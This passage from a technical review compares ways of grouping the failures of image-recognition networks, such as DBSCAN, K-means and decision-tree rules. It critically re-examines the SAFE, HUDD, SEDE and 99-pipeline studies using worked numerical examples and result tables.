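Only single linkage separates the failures by cause. The other three produce compact clusters that each contain four failures from each cause, so their purity is 50%. *Information-theoretical measures identify accurate low-resolution representations of protein configurational space* (2022) describes the same problem with average linkage, which can split elongated clusters and merge parts of neighbouring ones.

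Single linkage can also find the ring. *Hausdorff clustering* (2008) reports that single linkage detects nested, concentric clusters very efficiently, while complete linkage tends to form compact groups. *Dynamical Search for Substructures in Galaxy Clusters, A Hierarchical Clustering Method* describes single linkage as one of very few techniques that can outline non-ellipsoidal clusters, and adopts it after tests on simulated galaxies.

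Single linkage is closely related to DBSCAN. If single linkage stops merging once all remaining gaps between clusters exceed epsilon, two failures share a cluster exactly when a chain of failures connects them in steps no longer than epsilon. DBSCAN gives the same clusters when MinPts is 1, because every failure is then a core point. HDBSCAN amounts to single linkage applied to the mutual reachability distance.

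The criticism is more accurate for HUDD, which uses Ward linkage. Fahmy and colleagues chose it to keep the variance within each cluster small. But if the tool stops merging early enough, it only splits an elongated cause into several clusters. In the example with two rows, stopping at four clusters gives a purity of 100% and a redundancy ratio of 2. The engineer would have to look at twice as many clusters as there are causes, but no cluster would mix them.

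### Two causes in one cluster

Single linkage is especially prone to merging separate causes through chaining. *A density-sensitive hierarchical clustering method* (Martínez-Pérez, 2012) describes two ways this happens. Two dense groups may have one pair of members that lie close together, or a string of isolated points may run from one group to the other.

Suppose a network fails on 200 dark images of people facing the camera and on 200 well-lit images of people who have turned away. Ten more failures, which are fairly dark and show a partly turned head, form a chain between the two groups. Each is within epsilon of the next, but not of the one after that. Single linkage merges all 410 failures. DBSCAN also merges them if MinPts is 3 or less, because each failure in the chain has three failures within epsilon, counting itself. If MinPts is 4, the failures in the middle of the chain are not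 core points, so the two groups stay separate.

Martínez-Pérez's remedy compares the link between two groups with how dense each group is. For a given distance, it finds the largest set of points in each group that are all within that distance of one another, and the largest such set that includes points from both groups. It then subtracts one from the size of each set. The groups can merge only if the figure for the shared set, multiplied by a setting α, is at least as large as the smaller of the two groups' figures. If the largest set in each group has four points and only one close pair connects the groups, the figure is 3 for each group and 1 for the shared set, so the groups stay apart as long as α is below 3. He also proves that average and complete linkage, although less prone to chaining, can fail to separate two dense groups joined by a single pair.

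No value of epsilon lets DBSCAN separate two causes of failure that overlap widely. Suppose a network fails on every image with light below 0.2 and, for a different reason, on every image with a head angle above 0.8. If inputs are spread evenly, the failures fill an L-shape that covers 36% of the square. The corner of the L, where the image is dark and the head is turned, is as dense as the two arms, so any epsilon small enough to split the cluster there would also break up the arms. DBSCAN therefore returns one cluster with a purity of 56%, even if all the corner images are counted towards the same cause.

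Suppose a network fails on dark images and on images with large angles, so that the failures form an L-shape when plotted by brightness and angle. Two overlapping boxes describe both causes perfectly, one with a limit on brightness and the other with a limit on angle. A decision tree does almost as well, putting all the dark images in one leaf and the well-lit images with large angles in another. Boxes work better than density-based clusters here, even though the L-shape is not convex, because each cause depends on one variable and the two regions just happen to overlap.

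Engineers may disagree about what counts as one cause. SAFE put head-pose failures with a hidden left eye in one cluster and those with a hidden right eye in another. Attaoui and colleagues consider this useful, since the training set might lack only one of the two kinds of picture. An engineer who sees "one eye hidden" as a single cause would find the second cluster redundant.

Rule methods can also split failures that share a cause, depending on how they divide the data beforehand. If dark images cause errors in fifty classes, an engineer using Barlow has to notice the same pattern in fifty trees. Clustering all the failures together avoids this. In the gaze study by Fahmy and colleagues, eyes looking straight ahead shared a cluster, although the network had labelled some "top centre" and others "top left". Another cluster also held eyes labelled "top centre", but they failed because the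 gaze angle was close to a class boundary. Sorting by the network's answer would have split the first cluster and mixed part of it with the second.

### The effect of leaving out correct inputs

For any small part of the feature space,

number of failures = number of test inputs × failure rate.

Box methods search for regions with a high failure rate, while clustering only the failures finds regions where the failure rate multiplied by the density of test inputs is high. In the diagonal band example, the test inputs were spread evenly, so the two criteria picked out the same regions. They can pick out different regions in test sets of real photographs, which are rarely spread so evenly.

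When test data is sampled unevenly, DBSCAN can split failures with a single cause into two clusters. Suppose a network fails whenever the head turns by more than 40°. The test pictures come from real drives, where people often turn by 40° to 50° to check a mirror and by 70° to 80° to look over a shoulder, but pass quickly through the angles in between. The test set has 100 failures in each of those two ranges and only four between them, at 54°, 58°, 62° and 66°. With epsilon at 1° and MinPts at 4, DBSCAN returns two clusters and four noise points. A decision tree gives the single rule "head turned by more than 40°", because every picture beyond 40° is a failure and further splits would not separate failures from correct pictures.

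The gap in the failures shows only that there were few pictures in between. The tree's rule implies that the network would fail throughout that range, but the only direct evidence for this is four pictures. An engineer with a simulator could check by generating more pictures there.

The number of failures can also mislead an engineer about risk. Consider a test set of 10,000 images:

| Images | Number | Failures | Failure rate | Share of all failures |
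|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 9,000 | 180 | 2% | 60% |
| Night | 200 | 80 | 40% | 27% |
| Other | 800 | 40 | 5% | 13% |
| All | 10,000 | 300 | 3% | 100% |

If the clusters match these three groups, the largest contains the daylight images. An engineer who takes the size of a cluster as a sign of danger would start there, although the network fails less often in daylight than on average. It fails twenty times as often on the night images as on the daylight images, but the night images account for fewer than half as many failures. Barlow's two thresholds would select only the night images, because their failure rate is 37 percentage points above the average and they account for more than 20% of all failures.

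The daylight failures still matter to a developer who wants to raise accuracy on this test set, because halving them would remove 90 errors, more than eliminating every failure on night images would. But this depends on the mix of images. If 25% of the images in actual use were taken at night, 70% in daylight and 5% in other conditions, and the failure rates stayed the same, the network would fail on about 12% of images, and 86% of those failures would be on night images.

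The program that fails when X and Y are both multiples of 4 is a more extreme case. Suppose a tester runs it on every pair of whole numbers in a large range and clusters the failures. Each failure is exactly 4 away from its nearest neighbours, so DBSCAN with epsilon set to 4 and MinPts set to 3 links them all into one cluster that spans the range. The failure rate there is one in sixteen, the same as for the program as a whole, so the cluster doesn't isolate a region where failure is more likely. Large boxes would do no better unless someone added the remainders after division by 4 as new variables.

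Engineers can fix much of this after clustering by counting the test images the network got right within epsilon of a cluster's core points and computing an approximate failure rate. For the daylight cluster, they would probably find thousands of these images among the failures.

A method can also include the correct inputs from the start and still find groups of any shape. Carlsson, Carlsson and Vejdemo-Johansson (2018), in *Fibres of Failure*, do this in four steps:

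1. Choose a few quantities by which to sort the inputs, including a measure of error. For a digit classifier, they use the probability that the network gives to the correct digit.
2. Divide the range of each quantity into overlapping intervals, which sorts the inputs into overlapping slices.
3. Cluster the inputs within each slice, using single linkage.
4. Connect any two clusters that share inputs, which gives a map of the whole dataset.

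Tightly connected parts of the map with similar levels of error then form the groups. Because error helps define the groups, inputs that the network handles well mostly fall into different groups from those it gets wrong, even if they look alike.

The method was tested on a network that classified 99% of clean handwritten digits correctly, but only 40% after a quarter of the pixels were flipped at random. It was run on five different selections of 16,000 digits from a pool of 10,000 clean and 10,000 corrupted ones. Each run gave about 40 failure groups, which together held 4,937 digits on average. Only about 10 of these were clean, and the groups contained roughly 62% of the corrupted digits.

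Forty groups is a lot for corrupted digits that all had the same kind of damage, which an engineer might call one cause. The number is high partly because Carlsson and colleagues also sorted the inputs by their correct digit, so that each group would have a single right answer. Their definition of a failure group is also broad. It includes any group of at least 15 members on which the network's accuracy was below 99.05%, its accuracy on clean digits. A group that the network read correctly 95% of the time could therefore count as a failure group even though, like the daylight images, it was much safer than average, since accuracy on the combined set was only about 70%.

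## What experiments found about purity, coverage and number of clusters

Carlsson and colleagues found forty groups for one kind of damage. Forty groups take longer to look through than one, but each is probably more uniform. This trade-off affects every experiment on clustering failures. Using more clusters usually makes them purer and captures more causes, whatever cluster shapes the algorithm can find. A comparison between two methods is therefore hard to interpret if one makes many more clusters than the other.

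### SAFE and HUDD on six networks

HUDD groups the failures' heatmaps with Ward linkage, once for each layer of the network. To decide how many clusters to keep, Fahmy and colleagues compute a score for each possible number k:

score = (1/k) · Σ (nⱼ/n) · Dⱼ,

where nⱼ is the size of cluster j, n is the number of failures and Dⱼ is the average distance between members of the cluster. The score falls as k grows, and HUDD stops where the fall levels off. It then keeps the layer with the lowest score.

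The shares nⱼ/n already add up to 1, so also dividing by k favours layers with many clusters. If two layers both have an average distance of 10, the one with 10 clusters scores 1.0 and the one with 20 clusters scores 0.5. HUDD would keep the layer with 20 clusters, although its clusters are no tighter.

*Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2022) compares HUDD with SAFE on six networks. Four detect gaze direction, closed eyes, head pose and face landmarks in simulated images, and the other two recognise traffic signs and eyeglasses in real photographs. The researchers trained every network except the landmark one ten times and report SAFE's median result. They ran HUDD only once per network because heatmap distances take so long to compute. Their significance tests treat that one result as exact and so don't account for how much HUDD might vary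 from run to run. SAFE's cluster count for the gaze network ranged from 14 to 31.

| Network | Clusters, SAFE / HUDD | Clusters with a 90% cut in variance, SAFE / HUDD | Unsafe values covered, SAFE / HUDD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze | 25 / 16 | 100% / 93% | 92% / 71% |
| Closed eyes | 26 / 14 | 100% / 29% | 64% / 50% |
| Head pose | 24 / 17 | 90% / 82% | 80% / 60% |
| Face landmarks | 64 / 71 | 90% / 85% | – |
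| Traffic signs | 9 / 20 | – | – |
| Eyeglasses | 2 / 14 | – | – |

The middle column of percentages measures how alike the images in a cluster are. For each simulator parameter, such as head angle or light intensity, the researchers compared the variance inside a cluster with the variance across all failures. A cluster counts as having similar images if the variance of at least one parameter is at least 90% lower inside it.

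SAFE did better on all four simulated networks, but this test is easier to pass with more clusters. Suppose failures are spread evenly over three parameters and the clusters divide each parameter's range into m equal pieces. Each piece then has 1/m² of the original variance, so eight clusters (two pieces per parameter) reduce the variance by 75% and 27 clusters (three pieces) by 89%, even if none of the parameters is related to the failures. Attaoui and colleagues acknowledge the effect for closed eyes, where SAFE's clusters averaged 15 images and were therefore more likely to be uniform. The result also depends on the threshold. When clusters had to show an 80% reduction in variance, all of HUDD's head-pose clusters passed, compared with 92% of SAFE's.

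The landmark network is the only case where SAFE had fewer clusters than HUDD and still performed slightly better, based on a single run of each tool.

The researchers also counted how many clusters had a plausible explanation. They listed "unsafe values" of the parameters, such as a gaze angle on the border between two classes. A cluster counted as explanatory if its average for a parameter was close to an unsafe value and the variance of that parameter fell by more than half. For closed eyes, all of SAFE's clusters met both conditions, compared with 8 of HUDD's 14. But Fahmy and colleagues had looked at HUDD's other six clusters and found narrow, almond-shaped eyes, or pupils partly behind the eyelid. An engineer could have recognised both, but the simulator had no parameter for eye shape. On the other two networks, SAFE and HUDD were almost level, at 86% each for gaze and 90% against 88%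 for head pose. HUDD's two unexplained head-pose clusters showed white teeth, which never appeared in the training images.

The last column of the table gives the share of unsafe values that at least one cluster captured. There were 14 unsafe values for the gaze and closed-eye networks and 10 for head pose, so SAFE's lead is two or three values per network. For closed eyes, both tools captured all of the most relevant values, which concern eyelid opening and pupil position. In the only run listed in full, the three extra values SAFE captured were two gaze angles and a head tilt.

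SAFE differs from HUDD in both its features and its clustering algorithm, so we can't tell from this experiment which difference helped. For the gaze network, the researchers credit the features, since VGG-16 picks up edges and eye shapes that heatmaps miss. For closed eyes, they credit the algorithm's ability to follow complex cluster shapes, citing the share of core points (90%). That evidence is doubtful because the gaze network had nearly the same share (88%), and there the two tools tied on explanatory clusters.

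### Ninety-nine combinations of features and algorithms

In *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (2024), Attaoui and colleagues tested 99 pipelines, covering every combination of 11 feature sets, three dimensionality reduction options (none, PCA or UMAP) and three clustering algorithms (K-means, DBSCAN or HDBSCAN). The feature sets came from four ImageNet networks, each with and without fine-tuning, two kinds of heatmap, and an autoencoder. They excluded hierarchical clustering, the algorithm HUDD uses, before the experiment because it had a low silhouette score on the head-pose failures.

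The study covers the gaze, closed-eye and head-pose networks, plus one that detects children left alone in a car, one that predicts steering angles and one that locates other cars on the road. The researchers altered correctly classified images in nine ways. They added noise, blurred or darkened the image, or shrank it inside a black border. They also drew masks, hands, sunglasses or eyeglasses on faces, and placed unfamiliar objects, such as a washing machine, on back seats.

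Each network received four to eight of these scenarios, 29 in total. Within a network, every scenario had the same number of images, and the researchers added that many ordinary failures. For instance, the head-pose set had 90 images for each of eight scenarios and 90 ordinary failures. A cluster counted as capturing a scenario only if at least 90% of the cluster's images showed that scenario.

The choice of features affected the results most. Averaged over all dimensionality reductions and clustering algorithms, purity was about 79% for ImageNet networks without fine-tuning, 52% for heatmaps and autoencoders, and 32% for fine-tuned networks. The researchers had fine-tuned on undamaged images, so the networks probably lost features that respond to noise or blur. Heatmaps show which parts of an image influenced the output, and those parts can differ between two equally blurred faces if a shadow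 falls on the mouth in one and on the eyes in the other.

Four of the pipelines help to separate the two differences between SAFE and HUDD. All four skip dimensionality reduction, and K-means stands in for HUDD's Ward linkage, which also prefers compact clusters:

| Average purity | K-means | DBSCAN |
|---|---|---|
| HUDD heatmaps | 52% | 58% |
| VGG-16 features | 93% | 88% |

Replacing heatmaps with VGG-16 features raises purity by 42 percentage points under K-means and 29 under DBSCAN. Replacing K-means with DBSCAN raises purity by 7 points on heatmaps and lowers it by 6 on VGG-16 features. SAFE's advantage over HUDD therefore probably came mainly from its features, at least for this kind of damage.

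Among the ImageNet networks without fine-tuning, the best algorithm depended on the dimensionality reduction. The next table averages the results for all four networks, with purity first and scenario coverage second:

| Reduction | K-means | DBSCAN | HDBSCAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% / 66% | 73% / 42% | 82% / 66% |
| PCA | 75% / 42% | 81% / 46% | 65% / 37% |
| UMAP | 88% / 73% | 92% / 95% | 70% / 42% |

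DBSCAN after UMAP is clearly the best combination. UMAP more than doubled DBSCAN's coverage, probably because it evens out the spacing of the groups.

### How many clusters the best results needed

Of the seven pipelines with an average purity above 90%, three used K-means. Their purity was close to that of the DBSCAN pipelines, but they captured fewer scenarios with far fewer clusters:

| Pipeline | Purity | Scenarios captured (of 29) | Clusters | Redundancy ratio |
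|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, K-means | 93.2% | 17 | 19 | 1.1 |
| VGG-16, UMAP, K-means | 91.0% | 20 | 24 | 1.2 |
| ResNet-50, UMAP, K-means | 91.9% | 15 | 18 | 1.2 |
| VGG-16, UMAP, DBSCAN | 94.3% | 28 | 174 | 6.2 |
| ResNet-50, UMAP, DBSCAN | 94.9% | 27 | 179 | 6.6 |
| Inception-V3, UMAP, DBSCAN | 90.7% | 29 | 161 | 5.6 |
| ResNet-50, HDBSCAN | 93.8% | 24 | 284 | 11.8 |

The number of scenarios K-means captured is uncertain. The figures for the three K-means pipelines are 17, 20 and 15, but the study's detailed coverage percentages imply 23, 24 and 21. The percentages also conflict with the cluster counts. For closed eyes, they imply that VGG-16 with UMAP and K-means captured three scenarios with two clusters, which is impossible because a cluster must be 90% one scenario. On either set of figures, K-means captured fewer scenarios than the best DBSCAN pipelines.

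Attaoui and colleagues think the extra clusters add little work, because they assume that an engineer can look through a cluster, shown as an animation, as quickly as a single image. On that assumption, 174 clusters save 91% of the work of inspecting all 1,990 spoiled images. If the engineer instead looks at five images per cluster, as the SAFE study assumed, 174 clusters require up to 870 images, compared with 120 for the 24 K-means clusters, and save only a little over half the work.

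Some of the redundancy may come from differences between the original images. The head-pose set has 72 combinations of eight kinds of damage and nine poses, with ten images each, and DBSCAN returned 77 clusters for it. The similar numbers could be a coincidence, since the gaze set has 32 combinations and DBSCAN returned 26 clusters. But images could plausibly group by both damage and pose. An engineer would then see "dark, looking left" and "dark, looking up" as separate clusters, when a single "dark" cluster would have been enough.

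### Whether cluster shape explains the difference

Attaoui and colleagues say that DBSCAN and HDBSCAN gave purer clusters because K-means can't handle non-convex ones. Their evidence comes from a decision tree that predicts a pipeline's purity from its components. In that tree, the clustering algorithm made a difference only among fine-tuned pipelines, where purity averaged 26% for K-means, 37% for DBSCAN and 32% for HDBSCAN. These pipelines had largely failed, since large clusters of randomly chosen images would average about 18% purity, and 11 of the 12 fine-tuned K-means pipelines captured no scenario.

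The results for the ImageNet networks without fine-tuning don't fit well with the explanation that non-convex clusters were the main difficulty. Over all three kinds of reduction, purity averaged 82.5% for K-means, 81.8% for DBSCAN and 72.4% for HDBSCAN. Without any reduction, K-means beat DBSCAN on both purity and coverage for all four networks. After UMAP, DBSCAN beat K-means for all four, but HDBSCAN did worse than K-means for all four. HDBSCAN can also follow clusters of any shape, so it should have shared DBSCAN's advantage if the explanation were right.

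Cluster size is another possible explanation. Splitting a cluster can never lower average purity if each cluster is weighted by its size. For example, if a cluster's most common scenario is darkness, with 60 images, an algorithm might split the cluster in two. The most common scenario in each part has at least as many images as darkness has there, so together these scenarios account for at least 60 images.

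The study gives every cluster equal weight when averaging purity, so splitting a cluster can lower the average. If a cluster of 90 dark images and 10 assorted ones splits into those two groups, the average of their purities will be below the original 90%. Smaller clusters usually have higher purity, though, even when they form at random. With four equally common scenarios, a random cluster of four images has an expected purity of 53%, compared with about 25% for a very large one.

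Three-quarters of the clusters from the VGG-16, UMAP and DBSCAN pipeline had at most 13 images. If the clusters counted above contained all the spoiled images, they would average about 11 images each for this pipeline and 83 for K-means with the same features and reduction. K-means came within about three points of DBSCAN's purity even though its clusters were much larger.

The number of clusters also limits coverage, since a cluster that is 90% one scenario can't capture another. With 24 clusters, K-means could capture at most 24 of the 29 scenarios. The researchers chose K for each network from the range 5 to 35 by the knee-point method, which picks the point where adding clusters no longer reduces the distances to the centres by much. Since K was at least 5 for each of the six networks, K-means made at least 30 clusters in total, but the count of 24 leaves out those that captured no injected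 scenario. A higher K might have captured more scenarios, and the knee-point method doesn't ensure that K is at least the number of causes.

Very small clusters can also capture scenarios by luck. If a set contains five equally common kinds of image, a random pair has a 4% chance of being two dark images. With 50 random pairs, there is an 87% chance that at least one is all dark. But most random pairs would be mixed, so luck can't explain DBSCAN's purity of 94%, and its clusters clearly reflect the damage. We don't know whether K-means would have done as well with as many clusters.

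DBSCAN also has the advantage that it can leave out images as noise, which K-means can't do. Suppose 90 images are easy to group and 10 are ambiguous. K-means has to assign the ambiguous ones to clusters, and if they all end up with the wrong scenario, at most 90% of the images are in the right cluster. DBSCAN could group the 90 in the same way and leave out the other 10, so that 100% of the images it clusters are in the right cluster.

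### Rare causes

In ordinary test sets, some causes of failure are much rarer than others. To imitate this, the researchers built ten new sets of failures for each network, with a random number of images for each scenario, and ran the eight best pipelines on them. They called a scenario infrequent if its share of the set was below the median of 18%.

| Pipeline | Coverage, frequent scenarios | Coverage, infrequent scenarios |
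|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, UMAP, DBSCAN | 100% | 85% |
| Inception-V3, UMAP, DBSCAN | 99% | 82% |
| Xception, UMAP, DBSCAN | 98% | 73% |
| ResNet-50, UMAP, DBSCAN | 98% | 71% |
| ResNet-50, HDBSCAN | 86% | 66% |
| VGG-16, K-means | 86% | 51% |
| VGG-16, UMAP, K-means | 87% | 46% |
| ResNet-50, UMAP, K-means | 77% | 34% |

An 18% share is not rare in the usual sense, since four scenarios and a group of ordinary failures would each make up 20% of a set if they were equally common. The head-pose sets have nine kinds of image, so almost all of their scenarios count as infrequent. At least 61 of the roughly 145 infrequent cases come from these sets, so the right-hand column partly reflects how well each pipeline handled the head-pose network.

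The results for narrower ranges are more informative. Between 5% and 20%, VGG-16 with UMAP and DBSCAN captured more than 90% of scenarios. No pipeline did well below 5%, where Inception-V3 with UMAP and DBSCAN was the best and the K-means pipelines all captured less than 35%. In a head-pose set of 405 images, 5% is about 20 images, and real causes can easily be rarer than that.

K-means has a weakness here that comes from the groups' sizes, not their shapes. It minimises the total squared distance from images to the centres of their clusters. Suppose it can add one more cluster. Separating 10 rare failures from 100 common ones in the same cluster would reduce the total by about 9D², where D is the distance between the two groups' centres. Halving another group of 100 that is spread evenly along a line of length w would reduce the total by about 6w². Separating the rare failures is therefore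 the better split only if D is greater than about 0.8w. DBSCAN can make a cluster of the 10 rare failures if they are close enough together and MinPts is not too high.

### Ordinary failures

Because blur and black borders are easy to see and ImageNet features pick them up well, Attaoui and colleagues also tested the pipelines on ordinary failures of the gaze, closed-eye and head-pose networks. They inferred likely causes from the simulator's settings, such as a head angle close to the border between two classes. For these failures, they counted a cluster as capturing its most common cause, without the 90% requirement.

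VGG-16 with UMAP and DBSCAN captured every cause, with a purity of 87%. Replacing DBSCAN with K-means again reduced coverage, this time to 51%, while purity stayed at 87%.

The purity figures are less impressive than they look. In the closed-eye set, 279 of the 283 failures share one cause, a pupil in an unrealistic position, so a single cluster containing all 283 would have a purity of 99%. The result for this network makes up a third of the average purity.

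HUDD's heatmaps did much better on these failures than on the spoiled images. With UMAP and DBSCAN, they reached 92% purity, the highest of all 99 pipelines, and captured 91% of the causes. The large advantage of VGG-16 features in the main experiment may therefore apply mostly to damage that affects the whole image. Fine-tuned features also did better here. Three fine-tuned pipelines that used UMAP and DBSCAN captured 86% to 95% of the causes, but their purity was only 52% to 55%.

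### Related results from 2026

*Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (2026) comes close to a partial replication on other kinds of data. It reports clustering the mistakes that networks made on Android apps and film reviews, using several features, dimensionality reductions and clustering algorithms. UMAP and DBSCAN again scored highest. On the apps, DBSCAN had a silhouette of 0.83 and a DBCV of 0.91, compared with 0.51 and 0.02 for K-means. On the reviews, DBSCAN scored 0.91 and 0.93, and K-means scored 0.17 and −0.28.

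High scores don't mean that the clusters match known causes, and DBCV in particular gives higher scores to the kind of cluster that DBSCAN is designed to find. The study also cites as evidence that failures in a good cluster have similar feature values, but this is close to circular because the algorithm used those features to form the cluster.

Algorithms that can find clusters of flexible shape don't always do better on ordinary images. *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) compares three algorithms on CIFAR-10 photographs after UMAP. K-means matched the true classes for 82% of the images, Ward linkage for 84%, and spectral clustering, which can follow non-convex shapes, for 71%. In TOPOMAP, K-means was part of the best combination on four of six datasets. Neither result concerns clusters of failures, but both make it doubtful that K-means is generally at a disadvantage on image features.

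*CAFD* (2026), which presents a method for finding faults in networks, estimates the number of distinct faults by the procedure of Aghababaeyan and colleagues, which clusters VGG-16 features with HDBSCAN. In the 99-pipeline study, VGG-16 with UMAP and HDBSCAN had a purity of 74% and captured 41% of the injected scenarios, far less than the same features with DBSCAN. Aghababaeyan and colleagues also included the correct and predicted classes and chose their settings partly by hand, so their clusters may be better than these figures suggest, but a fault count based on this procedure could still be far from the true number.

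*ProbeAgent* (2026) describes a method that groups the failures of AI agents by first linking similar ones, as density-based methods do. Because chains of links can join failures that have little in common, the method then checks the overall similarity of each group and splits any that are too varied. This preference for compact groups limits the shapes they can take, but is meant to keep failures with different causes apart.

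### Testing clusters and boxes on the same failures

The SAFE study and the 99-pipeline study compare DBSCAN with hierarchical clustering and K-means. Neither tests hyper-rectangles, and both mention decision trees for explaining failures only as related work. Attaoui and colleagues object that such trees need simulator parameters and so can't explain failures on real photographs, but Barlow avoids this requirement by growing trees on a network's features.

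To test whether cluster shape matters, researchers would need to give each algorithm the same features and the same number of clusters. For the head-pose set, this would mean running K-means with enough clusters to capture 77 groups of spoiled images, as DBSCAN did. Ideally, they would report purity and coverage at several sizes, such as 10, 20, 40 and 80 clusters. They would also need to weight purity by cluster size and count the images each method leaves out. If DBSCAN still performed better, shape would be a much more convincing explanation.

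Adding hyper-rectangles to the comparison would require images the network gets right as well as ones it gets wrong. Some of the images it gets right should be spoiled ones. Otherwise, every dark image in the data would be a failure, and a hyper-rectangle could not give a realistic failure rate for darkness. One decision tree could use the same VGG-16 features as the clustering algorithms, and a second could use simple measurements such as average brightness, sharpness and the width of any black border. Treating each leaf with a high failure rate as a cluster would allow purity, scenario coverage and redundancy to be measured in the same way as for the clustering algorithms.

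The second tree would probably need only one or two thresholds to describe dark images or images with a black border, while DBSCAN might return several clusters for them. A hand over the face would be harder for the tree to describe because none of these measurements is specific to hands. In that case, the cause might be visible only in a cluster of pictures.

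## What an engineer can learn from a cluster and from a rule

A cluster comes with no description, so an engineer has to look at its images and work out what they have in common. This is easy when the images show faces with hands over them. A hyper-rectangle is defined by explicit limits, such as "brightness below 0.3", which the engineer can read without looking at any images. With either method, the engineer still has to judge whether the description identifies the cause of the failures.

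### How a rule can mislead

A decision tree splits the data on the variable that best separates failures from correct inputs, whether or not that variable causes the failures. Suppose a network that finds pedestrians in photographs from a road camera fails on 100 of 200 dark photographs and on none of 800 bright ones. Nobody recorded brightness, but the car's log shows that the headlights were on for 180 of the dark photographs and 20 of the bright ones.

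If the network fails on half of the dark photographs whether the headlights are on or off, the rule "headlights on" still scores very well, with a failure rate of 45% (90 of 200) and an error coverage of 90%. An engineer who believed the rule might look for glare from the headlights or even dim them, which could cause more failures. A rule on brightness would score only slightly better, at 50% and 100%, so if the light meter were inaccurate, the brightness rule could score lower than the headlight rule.

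A rule's limits can also look more exact than they are. A limit of 50.34° on head angle only marks where the algorithm happened to split some failing pictures from some correct ones. If few pictures lie near that limit, 48° or 53° might have worked equally well.

### How a cluster can mislead

Someone looking through a folder of failures sees everything the pictures have in common, including traits that didn't cause the failures, some of which are shared by coincidence. Suppose a viewer might notice any of 20 unrelated traits, such as a beard or a light background, and half of all pictures have each one. If five pictures are drawn at random, there is a 72% chance that at least one trait is present in all of them or absent from all of them. With ten pictures, the chance is 4%.

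The pictures in a cluster may also share traits that have nothing to do with the failures. VGG-16 features group pictures that look alike, so a cluster may consist of bearded men in poor light when only the light matters. The folder holds only pictures that the network got wrong, so the viewer can't see that the network handles bearded men well in daylight. Showing each cluster beside a few similar-looking pictures that the network got right would help.

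An engineer who looks at a cluster's images may also settle on an incomplete explanation. *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events*, which presents SEDE, gives the example of a cluster of faces turned to the left. An engineer might conclude that the head's direction causes the failures and miss that they also require light from a certain angle.

### How well people name a cluster

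Attaoui and colleagues tested this with an online questionnaire for 19 PhD students in Luxembourg and Ottawa. Each student saw pictures from three of SAFE's clusters, one cluster for each of three networks (gaze, closed eyes and head pose). One question showed five pictures, another ten and another fifteen. The students ticked descriptions of what the pictures had in common, such as eyes looking between top right and top centre, or chose "none of the above". The researchers compared the answers with the likely causes they had worked out from the simulator's settings.

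With five pictures, 89% of the students found the right feature, compared with 84% for ten and 74% for fifteen. The researchers suggest that more pictures are harder to keep in mind and more likely to include some that don't belong. If 90% of a large cluster shares one cause, five random pictures will all show it 59% of the time, but fifteen only 21%. A viewer looking for a feature that every picture shares may then choose the wrong one.

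None of the differences was statistically significant, and the researchers conclude that five pictures are enough. But with only 19 students, the test was unlikely to find a difference. The percentages correspond to 17, 16 and 14 students, and only a fall from 17 to 10 or fewer would have been significant at the 5% level by the same test. The test also treats the three sets of answers as coming from different people, although every student answered all three questions.

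Attaoui and colleagues regard 89% as a lower bound for experienced practitioners, since the students were new to the task. But the students chose from a list of possible answers, which made the task much easier. An engineer with a new network has no list and would have to think of "the pupil is mostly under the eyelid" unprompted. All the pictures came from simulators, and none of the participants was a practising safety engineer. The questionnaire also tested only whether participants could see what the pictures in a cluster had in common, so it would not have revealed a wrong theory about why the network failed.

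### The cost of looking

At five pictures per cluster, the 20 head-pose clusters from SAFE's worked example take 100 pictures. Across the six networks in the SAFE study, the share of failures that an engineer would have to view ranged from about 1% for eyeglasses to 26% for closed eyes. The most accurate pipelines in the later comparison of 99 produced far more clusters. The following table compares SAFE's example with the 174 clusters from VGG-16, UMAP and DBSCAN, assuming that naming a cluster takes one minute and that people name 2 in 19 wrongly, as the students did:

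| | 20 clusters | 174 clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures to view | 100 | Up to 870 |
| Share of all the pictures | 6% of 1,580 | 44% of 1,990 |
| Time | 20 minutes | 2 hours 54 minutes |
| Clusters named wrongly | 2 | 18 |

The 174 clusters came from six networks, so an engineer working on one network would have 29 on average. For head pose, however, there were 77 clusters, or up to 385 pictures out of 720.

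The comparison assumes that an animated cluster takes no longer to view than a single image. This is plausible for the fifth cluster of dark faces, which a viewer might dismiss in two seconds. But the viewer has to look at a cluster to find out that it is redundant, and someone used to dismissing dark clusters could miss one in which the faces are also covered by a hand. Neither study reports how long anyone took.

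Redundancy is also useful, because if six clusters share a cause and an engineer misnames one, the other five will probably reveal the mistake. Seeing "dark, looking left" next to "dark, looking up" also shows that the direction doesn't matter. Sorting the folders by similarity would make such comparisons easier.

### Turning a cluster into a rule with a simulator

SEDE removes the need to name a cluster by eye. It starts from real photographs, which have no recorded settings, and uses a simulator to find settings that produce similar failures:

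1. HUDD sorts the failing photographs into clusters.
2. For each cluster, a genetic algorithm makes three searches. The first generates 25 varied pictures that belong to the cluster. The second looks for a failing picture close to each of these, and the third for a correct picture as close as possible to each failing one.
3. A rule-learning algorithm called PART compares the settings of the failing and correct pictures and derives rules that separate them.
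4. SEDE generates new pictures that satisfy the rules and retrains the network on them.

SEDE decides whether a simulated picture belongs to a cluster by measuring the distance between its heatmap and that of the cluster's most central picture. The picture belongs if it is no farther away than the cluster's farthest member. This test treats the cluster as a ball, so SEDE would gain little from a density-based cluster with an irregular shape unless it also used a different test.

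PART grows part of a decision tree, turns the leaf that covers the most pictures into a rule, removes those pictures and starts again. The rules apply in order, which makes them harder to read than a single box. One example in the SEDE paper has five:

- If the head is turned more than 50.34°, the network fails.
- Otherwise, if it is turned less than 13.34°, the network is correct.
- Otherwise, if it is tilted more than 60° and turned more than 30°, the network fails.
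- Otherwise, if it is tilted 60° or less, the network is correct.
- Otherwise, the network fails.

Working through the exceptions reduces this list to two boxes. The network fails if the head is turned more than 50.34°, or if it is turned at least 13.34° and tilted more than 60°. The engineer has to do this simplification because SEDE doesn't.

The researchers tested SEDE on one network that locates points on a face and two that classify head poses. They used two simulators, a basic one with 13 settings and a more realistic one with 23. HUDD found 31 clusters, and SEDE derived rules for 26 of them. In one of the other five, the cause may have been jewellery, which the simulator couldn't draw. For each rule, the researchers generated 500 new pictures that satisfied it and compared them with random pictures from the same simulator:

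| Network and simulator | Failure rate, random pictures | Failure rate under the rules, average | Failure rate under the rules, range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head pose, basic | 13.0% | 50.0% | 20.2–93.8% |
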